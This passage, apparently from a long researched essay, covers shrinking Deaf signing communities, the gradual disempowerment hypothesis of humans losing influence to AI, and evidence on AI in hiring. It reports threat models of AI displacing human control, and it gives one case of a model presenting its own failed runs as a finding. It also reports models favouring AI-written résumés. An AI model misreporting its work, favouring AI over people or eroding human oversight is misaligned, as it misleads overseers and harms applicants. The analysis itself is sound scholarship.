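School records suggest that the community will shrink. In 2014, services for deaf pupils in ordinary schools recorded about 60 who mainly signed, 100 who combined signs with speech and 715 who only spoke. If the 160 who signed were spread evenly over 13 years of school, about 12 would reach adulthood each year. With 80-year lives, that would sustain a community of about 1,000. McKee estimates that there are now 2,000 to 3,000 deaf signers. The records miss some children, and people who join the community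 later could make up part of the difference, but it would take many of them to close the gap.

Schools for deaf children in Australia have closed, but other schools have started teaching Auslan. A primary school in Brisbane has taught deaf and hearing pupils together in Auslan and English since 2001. In Victoria, 31,355 pupils at government schools were studying Auslan in 2020, according to The City Journal. Nearly all of them must be hearing, since Australia has only a few thousand deaf signers.

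Interpreters were scarce even when Johnston was writing. ORIMA Research found 302 active interpreters in 2002–03, and half of the deaf people who needed one for a doctor's appointment said they had gone without. Hodge writes that the national disability insurance scheme has since improved matters for deaf Australians, but that its planners have tended to refuse or cut funding for Auslan tutors and interpreters for families with deaf children.

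Auslan's legal position is weaker than its popularity suggests. The federal government recognised it in a 1991 policy paper, but no legislation had done so by 2010, according to *Signs of Change*. Families have had to rely on disability law instead. In one case that Hodge describes, a federal court found that Queensland's education department had unreasonably withheld Auslan interpreters from deaf pupils.

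### Why numbers matter to a language

People disagree about whether those with Down syndrome lose support as their numbers fall. Falling numbers affect signers more directly, because a language is only useful if there are other people to use it with.

Each institution needs a minimum number of people within reach. A class needs several deaf children of similar age in one city. The Brisbane programme needs a teacher, a specialist teacher of the deaf and a fluent signer. In New Zealand, membership of the deaf sports federation fell from 300 in 1999 to 155 in 2013. Fewer sports remained viable, and the national deaf games, the biggest event in the Deaf calendar, moved to every second year. When an institution closes or shrinks, deaf teenagers have fewer places to learn sign language, and families have less reason to choose it.

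Some of these losses had causes other than falling numbers. A Queensland school for deaf children closed by 1981, before implants could have emptied it, because the state was moving pupils into ordinary schools. A board whose members could all hear closed Sydney's Stanmore Deaf Club in 1993, according to a Deaf participant in one of van Steenwyk's focus groups. Young deaf people now also arrange their social lives by text and video call. The losses therefore resulted partly from decisions that officials and board members could have made differently.

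There is no fixed number of users below which a sign language dies out. A survey that McKee describes rated Ethiopian Sign Language, with 70,000 users, as more endangered than New Zealand Sign Language. *Is Lhasa Tibetan Sign Language emerging, endangered, or both?* estimates that its subject has about 300 users and notes that some small languages last while many large ones have disappeared. The number of users matters less than whether children are learning the language and can meet others who use it.

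On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where hereditary deafness was once common, many hearing people also signed. After about 1860, hearing children had fewer deaf children to sign with. *The historical demography of the Martha's Vineyard signing community* infers that the hearing signers then aged along with the deaf signers. A sign language may therefore not last long once deaf children stop using it, even if many hearing people sign.

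Talk of decline could also speed it up. After the 2013 census, the father of a deaf seven-year-old told a newspaper that New Zealand Sign Language was "probably not really a living language" and that he did not want his child to identify with a dwindling community. McKee points out that the family had chosen speech long before the census, so he was using it to justify an earlier decision. But other parents may have read the article before choosing.

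In McKee's survey of 112 parents, only a quarter said their deaf child was signing, but 49% thought the child was likely to use sign language later in life. Many of these parents are counting on a Deaf community that their child can join as an adult, just as Ithaca's travellers counted on the railway in bad weather. Each family can reasonably expect the community to be there, but it may not be there if most families wait to have their children sign.

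Despite these figures, 56% of 254 people surveyed from New Zealand's signing community expected it to be stronger in thirty years, and only 12% expected it to be weaker. One reason may be that New Zealand Sign Language gained status while losing young users. Parliament made it an official language in 2006, which brought new work, such as advising officials and teaching the public. Much of this work fell on a few capable people who were already running Deaf organisations.

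### Whether the loss wrongs anyone

Some Deaf critics have accused doctors who promote implants of cultural genocide. The psychologist Harlan Lane, who made the most developed case against implanting young children, argued that Deaf people are an ethnic minority with their own language, customs and history, and that a deaf baby belongs with them. Few people would operate on a healthy child from an ethnic minority to make them part of the majority, even to spare them prejudice, and Lane thought deaf children should be protected from such surgery too.

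Robert Sparrow, the critic of the duty to have the best child, defended part of this view in *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005). He argued that the disadvantages of deafness are not enough to show that Deaf culture should disappear. Members of other minorities are also worse off for not sharing the majority's language, and we don't usually draw that conclusion about their cultures.

The main reply is that a culture has no claim on a child whose parents do not belong to it. Hearing parents have their own language and way of life to share, and a baby who has never met a Deaf person has no Deaf culture to lose. The bioethicist Dena Davis also argued that children have a right to an open future, and that deafness narrows their choice of work, friends and partners. If Deaf people could veto implants, a child would have to give up hearing so that other people could keep their community.

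This is a convincing argument against banning implants. Waiting until the child can consent doesn't solve the problem, because implants work much less well for people who are deaf from birth and get them late. But the open-future argument also counts against teaching an implanted child only spoken language. Some of the young people McKee interviewed said that learning sign language late, or having little access to it, had put a barrier between them and the Deaf community. Parents who teach both signed and spoken language from the start keep more of the child's options open.

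Some clinicians worry that signing takes time away from learning to speak. A 2017 American study by Ann Geers and colleagues found that children with implants later spoke and read better if their families did not sign. But families may have kept signing because their child was making slow progress with speech, so the study doesn't show that signing caused the difference. A speech-only upbringing is much riskier for a child who gains little from an implant, since it may leave the child without any fluent language.

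The philosopher Neil Levy raised a harder problem for Lane in a 2002 article about Martha's Vineyard. Removing the disadvantages of being deaf would require the hearing majority to learn to sign, as hearing islanders did. But deaf islanders mixed so freely with their neighbours that they had little need for a separate Deaf culture. Full inclusion might therefore end the culture that Lane wanted to protect. A defender of Deaf culture could answer that at least the language would survive, and that deaf people would give up their separate institutions because they no longer needed them.

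The complaint is strongest against governments and professionals who favour implants over signing. New Zealand offers free implants to deaf children under six, while parents told McKee that they got too little help with learning to sign. If a health service paid for both implants and sign language teaching, and clinicians presented both fairly, a decline in signing would be much harder to call a wrong. Deaf people can reasonably object, without claiming that the child belongs to them, when clinicians tell parents to stop signing without good evidence that it does harm.

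Deaf adults have claims of their own, whatever parents choose for their children. In *Deaf Identity Under Pressure*, deaf Icelanders told interviewers they were anxious about the future because their community was shrinking. Most of them will never switch to speech, so they will need interpreters, and eventually care workers who can sign, for decades after the last school for deaf children has closed.

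## The argument that humans could lose influence to AI without a takeover

Deaf signers and people with Down syndrome live among a larger population that can support them if it chooses to. If people in general lost influence to AI, they would have no larger human group to turn to. Kulveit and colleagues fear this outcome from gradual disempowerment, a hypothesis they set out in January 2025. They published a conference version that July.

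### The six claims

The argument has six steps:

1. The economy, culture and the state are large systems that people take part in and that shape their future. These systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep the systems on their side through explicit control, such as votes and purchases, and through implicit alignment.
3. If AI does more of the work these systems need, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
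4. The systems already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

An army is a simple example of the second claim. Voters control it explicitly by electing the government that commands it. But any government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, even a dictatorship, also has to worry that they will refuse. A government with an army of machines would not have this worry.

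The third claim is the hardest to test, because no society has ever managed without human workers. A crude version of it is clearly wrong, since rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for them expect to draw a pension one day, so this spending doesn't show how generous a state would be if hardly anyone worked.

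### The economy

Managers make most of the small decisions in the economy. One replaces a customer service team with AI because it costs less, and another lets AI choose suppliers because it reacts faster. A company that refuses to make such changes may lose customers to cheaper rivals. It may also grow more slowly, since an accountant takes years to train, while a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle.

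Workers who lose their jobs lose their wages, and with them much of their power as consumers. They also can no longer strike or object from the inside when a company does something harmful.

At first, AI may not appear to be replacing people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If one lawyer with AI does the work of five, the other four are no longer needed, even though a human still signs every document.

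Humans could lose some influence even before AI can do their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and institutions stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. A student decides against a long training course, a firm stops hiring juniors, and a ministry cuts college places. Each decision is reasonable if the forecast is right, but together they make skilled people scarcer, which gives employers another reason to use AI. The forecast is therefore partly self-fulfilling. If AI then proves less capable than expected, training the missing workers could take a decade.

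Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. If computing power worth 50 cents can do an hour of bookkeeping, an employer has little reason to pay a human bookkeeper much more than 50 cents an hour. In the model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. People may still do some work that economic growth does not depend on.

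Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people control a shrinking share of the economy but may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials. Much more would have to go wrong for this than for relative disempowerment, because even a small share of a vastly larger economy could feed everyone.

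### Culture

In culture, readers, viewers and lonely people make many of the choices. Someone reads an AI-written article because it is free, or talks to an AI companion because it is available at three in the morning. A publisher that uses only human writers pays more and publishes less than its competitors.

Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. A movement that taught its followers not to work, eat or raise children would soon run out of followers. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves could keep such a movement going. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which criticizes most of the argument, calls this a great point.

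*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. Its only citation for these three effects is one work from 2014, which is thin support. Disempowerment could also start elsewhere, since a country might automate its offices and army while its people's values stay much the same.

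### The state

Officials face similar choices. A minister asks AI to draft a bill, a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with AI, and a general buys autonomous weapons because a rival country has them. Refusing would mean slower services, higher taxes or a weaker army. But as officials make these choices, the state needs fewer civil servants and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and less tax from ordinary workers, who can demand something in return.

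Elections could continue even as people lost influence to AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical world around 2049 in which people still elect representatives, who approve whatever algorithms recommend because nobody can follow the reasoning. This scenario is speculative, but it explains why high turnout would not show that voters still had influence.

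The tax system would change early. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood show that the maximum revenue from taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Suppose workers earn 60% of national income and the government taxes their earnings at 30%, raising 18% of national income. If workers' share falls to 10%, the same rate raises only 3%, and the government needs to raise another 15% of national income from other sources to keep its revenue the same.

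Oil states are the closest real example of states that do not need their workers' taxes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman to argue that such states lose their reason to look after citizens, and asserts that most people there live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have used oil money to give citizens public jobs and subsidies, though citizens of both countries have little say in how they are governed. The oil states are therefore better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would become poor. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of wealth if they exist before it arrives.

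### How a loss in one system weakens the others

People who lose influence in one system can normally use another to defend themselves. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote for a party that promises to tax AI companies. But by then those companies may provide most of the government's revenue and threaten to move abroad, and AI-made media may have persuaded many voters that such taxes are foolish. Consumers who dislike that media could pay for something better only if they still had wages. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible because each defence relies on another system still working for people.

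*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegating decisions does not by itself meet this definition. People already delegate to doctors, accountants and ministers, and they stay in charge as long as they can change the goals, the rules or the person. Showing that a country was on the path to disempowerment would require evidence that people were losing these ways of taking back control, as well as evidence that AI was making more decisions.

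### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early version of this argument in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He expected AI to be much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For example, a police force might use it to reduce reported crimes rather than actual crimes. As the gaps between what was measured and what people wanted grew, and people became less able to correct them, humanity would be "going out with a whimper".

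In 2021, Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other. People gradually lose track of what these companies make and why. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Stopping one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection could apply to AI. If AI systems vary, new systems inherit traits from old ones, and companies copy some kinds more than others, then the traits of the most copied systems will spread. He feared that competition would favour systems that displace people and serve their own interests, whatever their designers wanted.

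All three describe competition producing an outcome that no one chose. Kulveit and colleagues' main addition is the idea of implicit alignment.

### Whether owners would stay in control

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI did what its operators wanted. Many critics reject this part of the argument. They accept that most people might lose influence, but think the people who own or command the AI would keep theirs.

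*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans could keep much of their influence even if AI does all the work. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest their money for them. If AI does earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, since companies can quickly make more copies. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50%. People with money would also still decide which books, films and AI companions sell, so they would keep much of their influence over culture.

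The same essay argues that competition is unlikely to force political leaders and the heads of AI companies to give up control. There are only a few dozen of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and honest AI could warn them where their choices were leading. The essay estimates that, if engineers solve alignment (making AI do what its operators want), all humans losing power anyway is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

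Wealth could become extremely concentrated. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that capital and labour have so far needed each other. A hammer, for example, is worth less when there are too few people to use it. This has limited how far owners of capital could pull ahead of everyone else. Full automation would remove this limit, and they expect the heirs of the most patient and skilful AI investors to end up owning almost everything. They see no obvious solution, though Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) quotes them as calling a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

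The ownership objection should therefore reassure very few people. Someone with no shares, no job and a vote that nobody needs has lost influence whether a few hundred owners are in charge or nobody is. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour would weaken society's reasons to care about people while entrenching those who already have power. But whether anyone is in charge still affects which responses could work. People could try to persuade, bargain with or overthrow a small group in control, and a law against excessive concentration of power could help, though none of this would work if no human were in control.

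In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a February 2026 reply to economists, Kulveit pointed out that a property right is often just a row in a database, which means something only because a state is able and willing to enforce it. Economists who assume secure ownership are therefore also assuming that the state still works for the owners. Kulveit also argued that AI far more capable than people could change what people want, much as parents shape what a five-year-old wants, so relying on human customers to keep culture in line with human interests is risky.

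Kulveit also criticised a standard argument that human work would keep its value because of comparative advantage. By this principle, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing takes time she could spend operating. But if she could make a copy of herself for a few cents an hour, the copy could type, and the secretary could earn no more than that. At that wage, hiring a human might not be worth the trouble.

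Kulveit warned that an analysis that depends on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, has only about a 0.6% chance of being right. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent. The warning also applies to the gradual disempowerment argument, whose six claims contain at least ten assumptions.

In an online discussion with Kulveit and colleagues, one critic asked for a simple story in which every step was plausible and AI ended up with the power. The critic wanted to know how shareholders would lose their money, and why a politician wouldn't win by promising to stop the waste. One co-author thought people could become seriously disempowered even if most safeguards held, and expected the question of AI rights to matter most and to shift first. If AI systems could own property, capital income would no longer all go to people.

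*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains one of the more complete stories of how humans could lose influence without a takeover. It describes about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Companies do best with AI that does not seek power but spends some resources on worthless aims of its own. People who profit from such AI come to believe that it deserves its share, or that the distant future is not their concern. Those who object use less AI, so their wealth grows more slowly and they have less influence. Humans' share of total wealth keeps shrinking. The essay calls this story possibly plausible and more convincing than expected, but the story depends on AI being somewhat misaligned for a long time. Millions of capable AI systems working on alignment might fix that, or might themselves be too misaligned to try.

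### Votes and taxes

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving companies run by AI a legal identity. In response to the worry that these companies would become too rich, it argues that people would still elect representatives, regulate AI and tax it. It adds that taxes might even do less economic damage than they do now, because an AI may not respond to a tax by working less.

Korinek and Lockwood work out what such a tax system might look like in two stages. In the first, AI displaces human workers but people are still the main consumers, so governments can replace taxes on wages with taxes on what people buy. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that involve no human consumer, so governments have to tax the capital of the AI systems directly.

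They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. Suppose this capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. With it, the capital grows by 16%, and people receive

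4 / 20 = 20%

of each year's return. Their income from the tax would more than double every five years, while four fifths of the return stayed with the AI systems. So even a tax that works exactly as intended could leave people relatively disempowered, though very rich.

It is harder to say who would collect the tax. A government that answers to voters could, but according to the argument about the state, governments will answer to voters less as they need them less. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the best policy but don't forecast whether anyone will adopt it. Votes and taxes would protect people only if voters used them while politicians still had strong reasons to listen.

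### Whether AI advisers would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks loyal AI advisers would largely solve the problem. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he proposes giving everyone an AI representative that pursues their interests and gives them advice. It could invest a person's savings as well as a bank would, and warn shareholders or voters when they were losing control of their company or government. To keep the representatives loyal, he would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, so that users could choose a version that did not favour the company.

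Readers raised two serious objections under his post. One argued that until AI is very good, the lawyers and officials of large organisations will make better use of it than an ordinary worker can. Once it is good enough that skill in using it doesn't matter, the worker will have no labour left to bargain with, so even a brilliant adviser couldn't help them negotiate. Another reader answered that "the powerful" are not one group. Parties, companies and states compete with each other, and some of them will want ordinary people as allies.

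The other objection was that states and corporations would have representatives too, and probably better ones. A citizen with a cheap adviser might face a government running tens of thousands of stronger systems, which could persuade the adviser to side with the government.

Advice also helps only people who want it. In the discussion with Kulveit and colleagues, one commenter suggested that an AI that faithfully follows people's wishes will not supply wisdom they lack. Someone who would rather not question a cherished belief can have an AI that never raises it. Another commenter replied that if only 1% of people listened to good advice, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but it would then stop shrinking, because those people would compete as well as anyone.

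That reply assumes that staying in charge is not a lasting handicap. Suppose one company requires human approval for important decisions and its rival does not. If the rule costs the company a tenth of its value once, it will always be 90% as large as its otherwise identical rival. But if the rule slows its growth from 20% a year to 18%, then after 50 years its relative size is

(1.18 / 1.20)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.43

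and after a century it is less than a fifth as large. Greenblatt's optimism is much easier to defend if the cost comes once. Trustworthy AI might make that possible, since it could act at full speed and still leave the final say over resources to people. If each new generation of AI needs slow and expensive checking, the cost recurs.

Some critics also doubt that handing over decisions is bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because people are often selfish and badly informed, refusing to let well-aligned AI take over could be a grave mistake. The argument is reasonable if people can check that the AI is well aligned and can reverse the decision. Without those conditions, they could hand control to a poorly aligned AI and be unable to take it back.

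### Conflict, resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only reinforcing feedback and leave out the correcting kind. He says they pay little attention to people noticing what is happening, organising and fighting back, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition.

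Jedlička gives several reasons to expect opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. People also tend to resist when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom. Countries will differ too, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers in different ways. He therefore expects many paths, some of which reverse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a global and permanent loss of human influence.

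He calls one possibility a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, before such AI exists. A bank can fail because customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a forecast of disempowerment could alarm people enough that they prevent it, or could persuade them that resistance is pointless.

This is a good criticism of any forecast of a smooth decline, but it does not show that people would win. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that societies which escaped earlier dangers may have been lucky. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them.

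One reply, also based on implicit alignment, is that a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them to write scripts. If AI could write the scripts, the same strike would do the studios little harm. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but assume that automated security forces could contain it. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when employers still need workers, though workers may not yet feel very threatened. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up, because a country that restricts AI and falls far behind its rivals in wealth or weapons might have to relax its restrictions.

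If Jedlička is right, job losses over the next few years should produce organised movements that win lasting limits on AI in at least some large economies. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such limits will tend to weaken as competitors ignore them.

### Proposed countermeasures

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they propose work in four areas. Researchers would measure how much influence people still have in each system. Governments would limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they produce. Institutions would strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI whose work people can understand, and AI delegates that represent individuals. Researchers would also study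 how to keep a whole society aligned with its members, which is a different problem from making one AI follow instructions.

The first area costs little and would be useful even to people who reject the hypothesis. The second is the hardest politically, because a country whose government acted alone would grow more slowly while others gained.

Some people hope to keep humans valuable by building AI that assists them instead of replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues included this aim in a list of research projects, but Greenblatt doubted that it would help much. He thought it would at best delay full automation a little. Better tools for workers might also speed up AI development. A delay could still be worthwhile if people used it to put other protections in place.

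Economists have concentrated on who gets the money from AI. Korinek and Lockwood favour public wealth funds that invest in AI, commitments by companies to share exceptional profits, and "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in AI companies. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing the units of text that AI systems process. Korinek and Lockwood think such a tax suits their first stage if it falls only on consumers' use of AI, because taxing businesses' use would distort investment.

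People also disagree about when to act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends delaying most of the work, since a slow problem leaves time to understand it and to develop better AI that can help solve it. The token tax proposal recommends acting before governments lose their reason to care. The right timing probably depends on the measure. Rules about oversight can wait until people know which decisions matter. A public wealth fund, however, needs tax money to buy shares, and it will be easier to set up while most voters still earn wages and governments still need them.

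## What is measured when employers and users choose AI over people

Gradual disempowerment is a forecast, but employers and users already make some of the choices it depends on, and researchers have begun to count them. Hiring is the best-studied case. Suppose an American firm has work for a junior accountant. A manager first decides whether to hire someone or give the work to AI. If the firm advertises the job, many applicants will write their résumés with AI, and the firm may use an AI model to rank the résumés.

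### Whether to hire anyone

The most detailed evidence on the manager's decision comes from the payroll records of ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how far AI language models could take over an occupation's tasks.

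The sample showed no sign of mass job losses. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and it still rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. In the two most exposed fifths their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. Since

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

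young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. The same measure gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Like the reduction rate for Down syndrome births, the 19% is a comparison with an expected number and not a fall from an earlier one. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Firms created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, rather than by dismissing those they had. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations. So the firm in the example probably keeps its junior accountants and does not advertise for another.

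Several findings suggest that AI is part of the cause. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to Claude or work on them with its help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. There was no such pattern in occupations where users mostly worked with Claude's help, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there.

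The most serious doubt is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, who might have had a bad few years for reasons other than AI. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes for workers aged 22 to 25 when the researchers adjust for other differences between occupations.

| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth | Does the 95% margin of error exclude zero? |
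|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | Yes |
| Working from home | 15 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | No |
| All three | 8 points | No |

Controlling for education halves the gap. But AI may be the reason graduates are struggling, and if so, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The payroll data alone therefore cannot establish whether AI caused the gap.

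Another reason for caution is that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. The sample also overrepresents large firms and manufacturers, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update by the same three economists, reports that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. The economists describe their results as early indicators, not as a measurement of what AI caused.

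Other researchers have found little effect on jobs overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and others, none of which found widespread declines in exposed occupations. This is compatible with a large effect on the young. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, that would come to at most

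0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2%

of all jobs in the sample. A study of total employment could easily miss a change of that size over three and a half years.

### Whether AI can do the job

A manager who uses AI instead of filling a post is betting that AI and the remaining staff can do the work. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. The two best models met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

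Such work needs an experienced checker. For example, a model running a pilot experiment set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the systems it was testing.

Epoch has since tested six newer models, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. None met the employee standard, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026.

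These results fit the payroll data reasonably well. If AI produces useful drafts with serious mistakes, a firm still needs someone who can spot the mistakes, but it may need fewer beginners to write drafts. However, the tasks all come from one research organisation, Epoch, and provide little direct evidence about accounting. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because a model could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step, which did not require anyone there to lose a job. A firm can hand over many small tasks in this way before it has to decide whether to keep a whole post.

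### How a model ranks the applicants

If the firm does advertise, it is sensible for an applicant to get help from software. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) cites a finding by Wiles and colleagues that algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hiring. The trouble for people who write their own résumés begins when the employer uses a model too.

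Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents and kept to a typical length. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so any consistent preference had to come from the writing.

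The larger models strongly preferred their own text to the human's. After adjusting for the quality of the writing, the reported bias was 67% to 82%. Bias here is the difference between how often a model chose its own text and how often it chose the human's, so these models chose their own about 84% to 91% of the time.

A model might choose its own summary because that summary is better, so the hard part is measuring quality. The researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and sentence structure, and had 18 people each compare 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them. These checks make it unlikely that quality explains the whole preference, but no list of features captures everything that makes a summary good.

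Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this preference could affect applicants. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gaps in accounting and sales were among the largest, while those in farming and the arts were smaller. The effect may be smaller in real hiring, because the models in the experiment were given only résumé summaries and no job description, whereas a recruiter's software would normally also have applicants' qualifications and experience.

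### Whether models favour themselves or all AI writing

If models favor AI writing in general, almost any good model will help an applicant. If each model favored its own writing instead, applicants would have to guess which one the employer used.

The main evidence for a shared taste is an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, first released as *AI-AI Bias* (2024) and published in *PNAS* in 2025. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models each wrote a description of every item, then chose between the human and AI versions. Human judges made some of the same choices for comparison.

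*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated the results from the original data. On average across all combinations of writer and judge, the models chose the AI version for 78% of products, 61% of papers and 63% of films. Models and people differed most on GPT-4's product descriptions, which the models chose between 77% and 95% of the time and the human judges chose 36% of the time. So better writing, as people judge it, does not fully explain the models' choices.

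But Żatuchin found no clear sign that a model preferred its own text to that of other models. The extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect an extra preference of five points almost certainly, but it could have missed one of two or three.

Part of the résumé study supports this. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with those of other models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own, but DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own to Llama's. One explanation, from earlier work that Żatuchin reviews, is that models rate text higher when it is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is predictable to it, and text from a similar model usually is too.

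The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Laurito and colleagues showed the models every pair in both orders. In the runs where the data show it, models chose the same position both times, whether first or second, for a median of 40% of items. Using both orders tends to cancel out this effect in the study's results, but an employer who runs each comparison only once would reject some applicants because of the order of the files.

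Most of the models in these experiments are now old, but the limited evidence suggests that newer ones are no fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater ability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and sometimes increased it.

### Who loses when a model prefers AI writing

Every applicant for the accounting job is human, so the model's preference results in one person getting an interview instead of another. *AI-AI Bias* warns of "implicit discrimination *against humans in general*", which is a misleading description of what happens in hiring.

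Suppose 100 equally good people apply for 10 interviews, and half of them use AI to write their résumés. Suppose also that using AI makes an applicant 60% more likely to get an interview, the top of Xu and colleagues' range. Each applicant who uses AI then has about a 12.3% chance of an interview, and each of the others has about a 7.7% chance. If everyone uses AI, they all have a 10% chance, the same as if nobody did. As with competitive embryo selection, each person has a reason to use AI, but nobody is ahead once everyone does. As AI use spreads, people who cannot or will not use it lose the most.

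The warning fits better where AI systems sell services themselves. If a company's purchasing software preferred AI-written text, it could choose an AI bookkeeping service's proposal over a human bookkeeper's, and people could lose work, though the bookkeeper could also have AI write the proposal. The experiments measured a preference for a style of text, not for AI workers over human ones.

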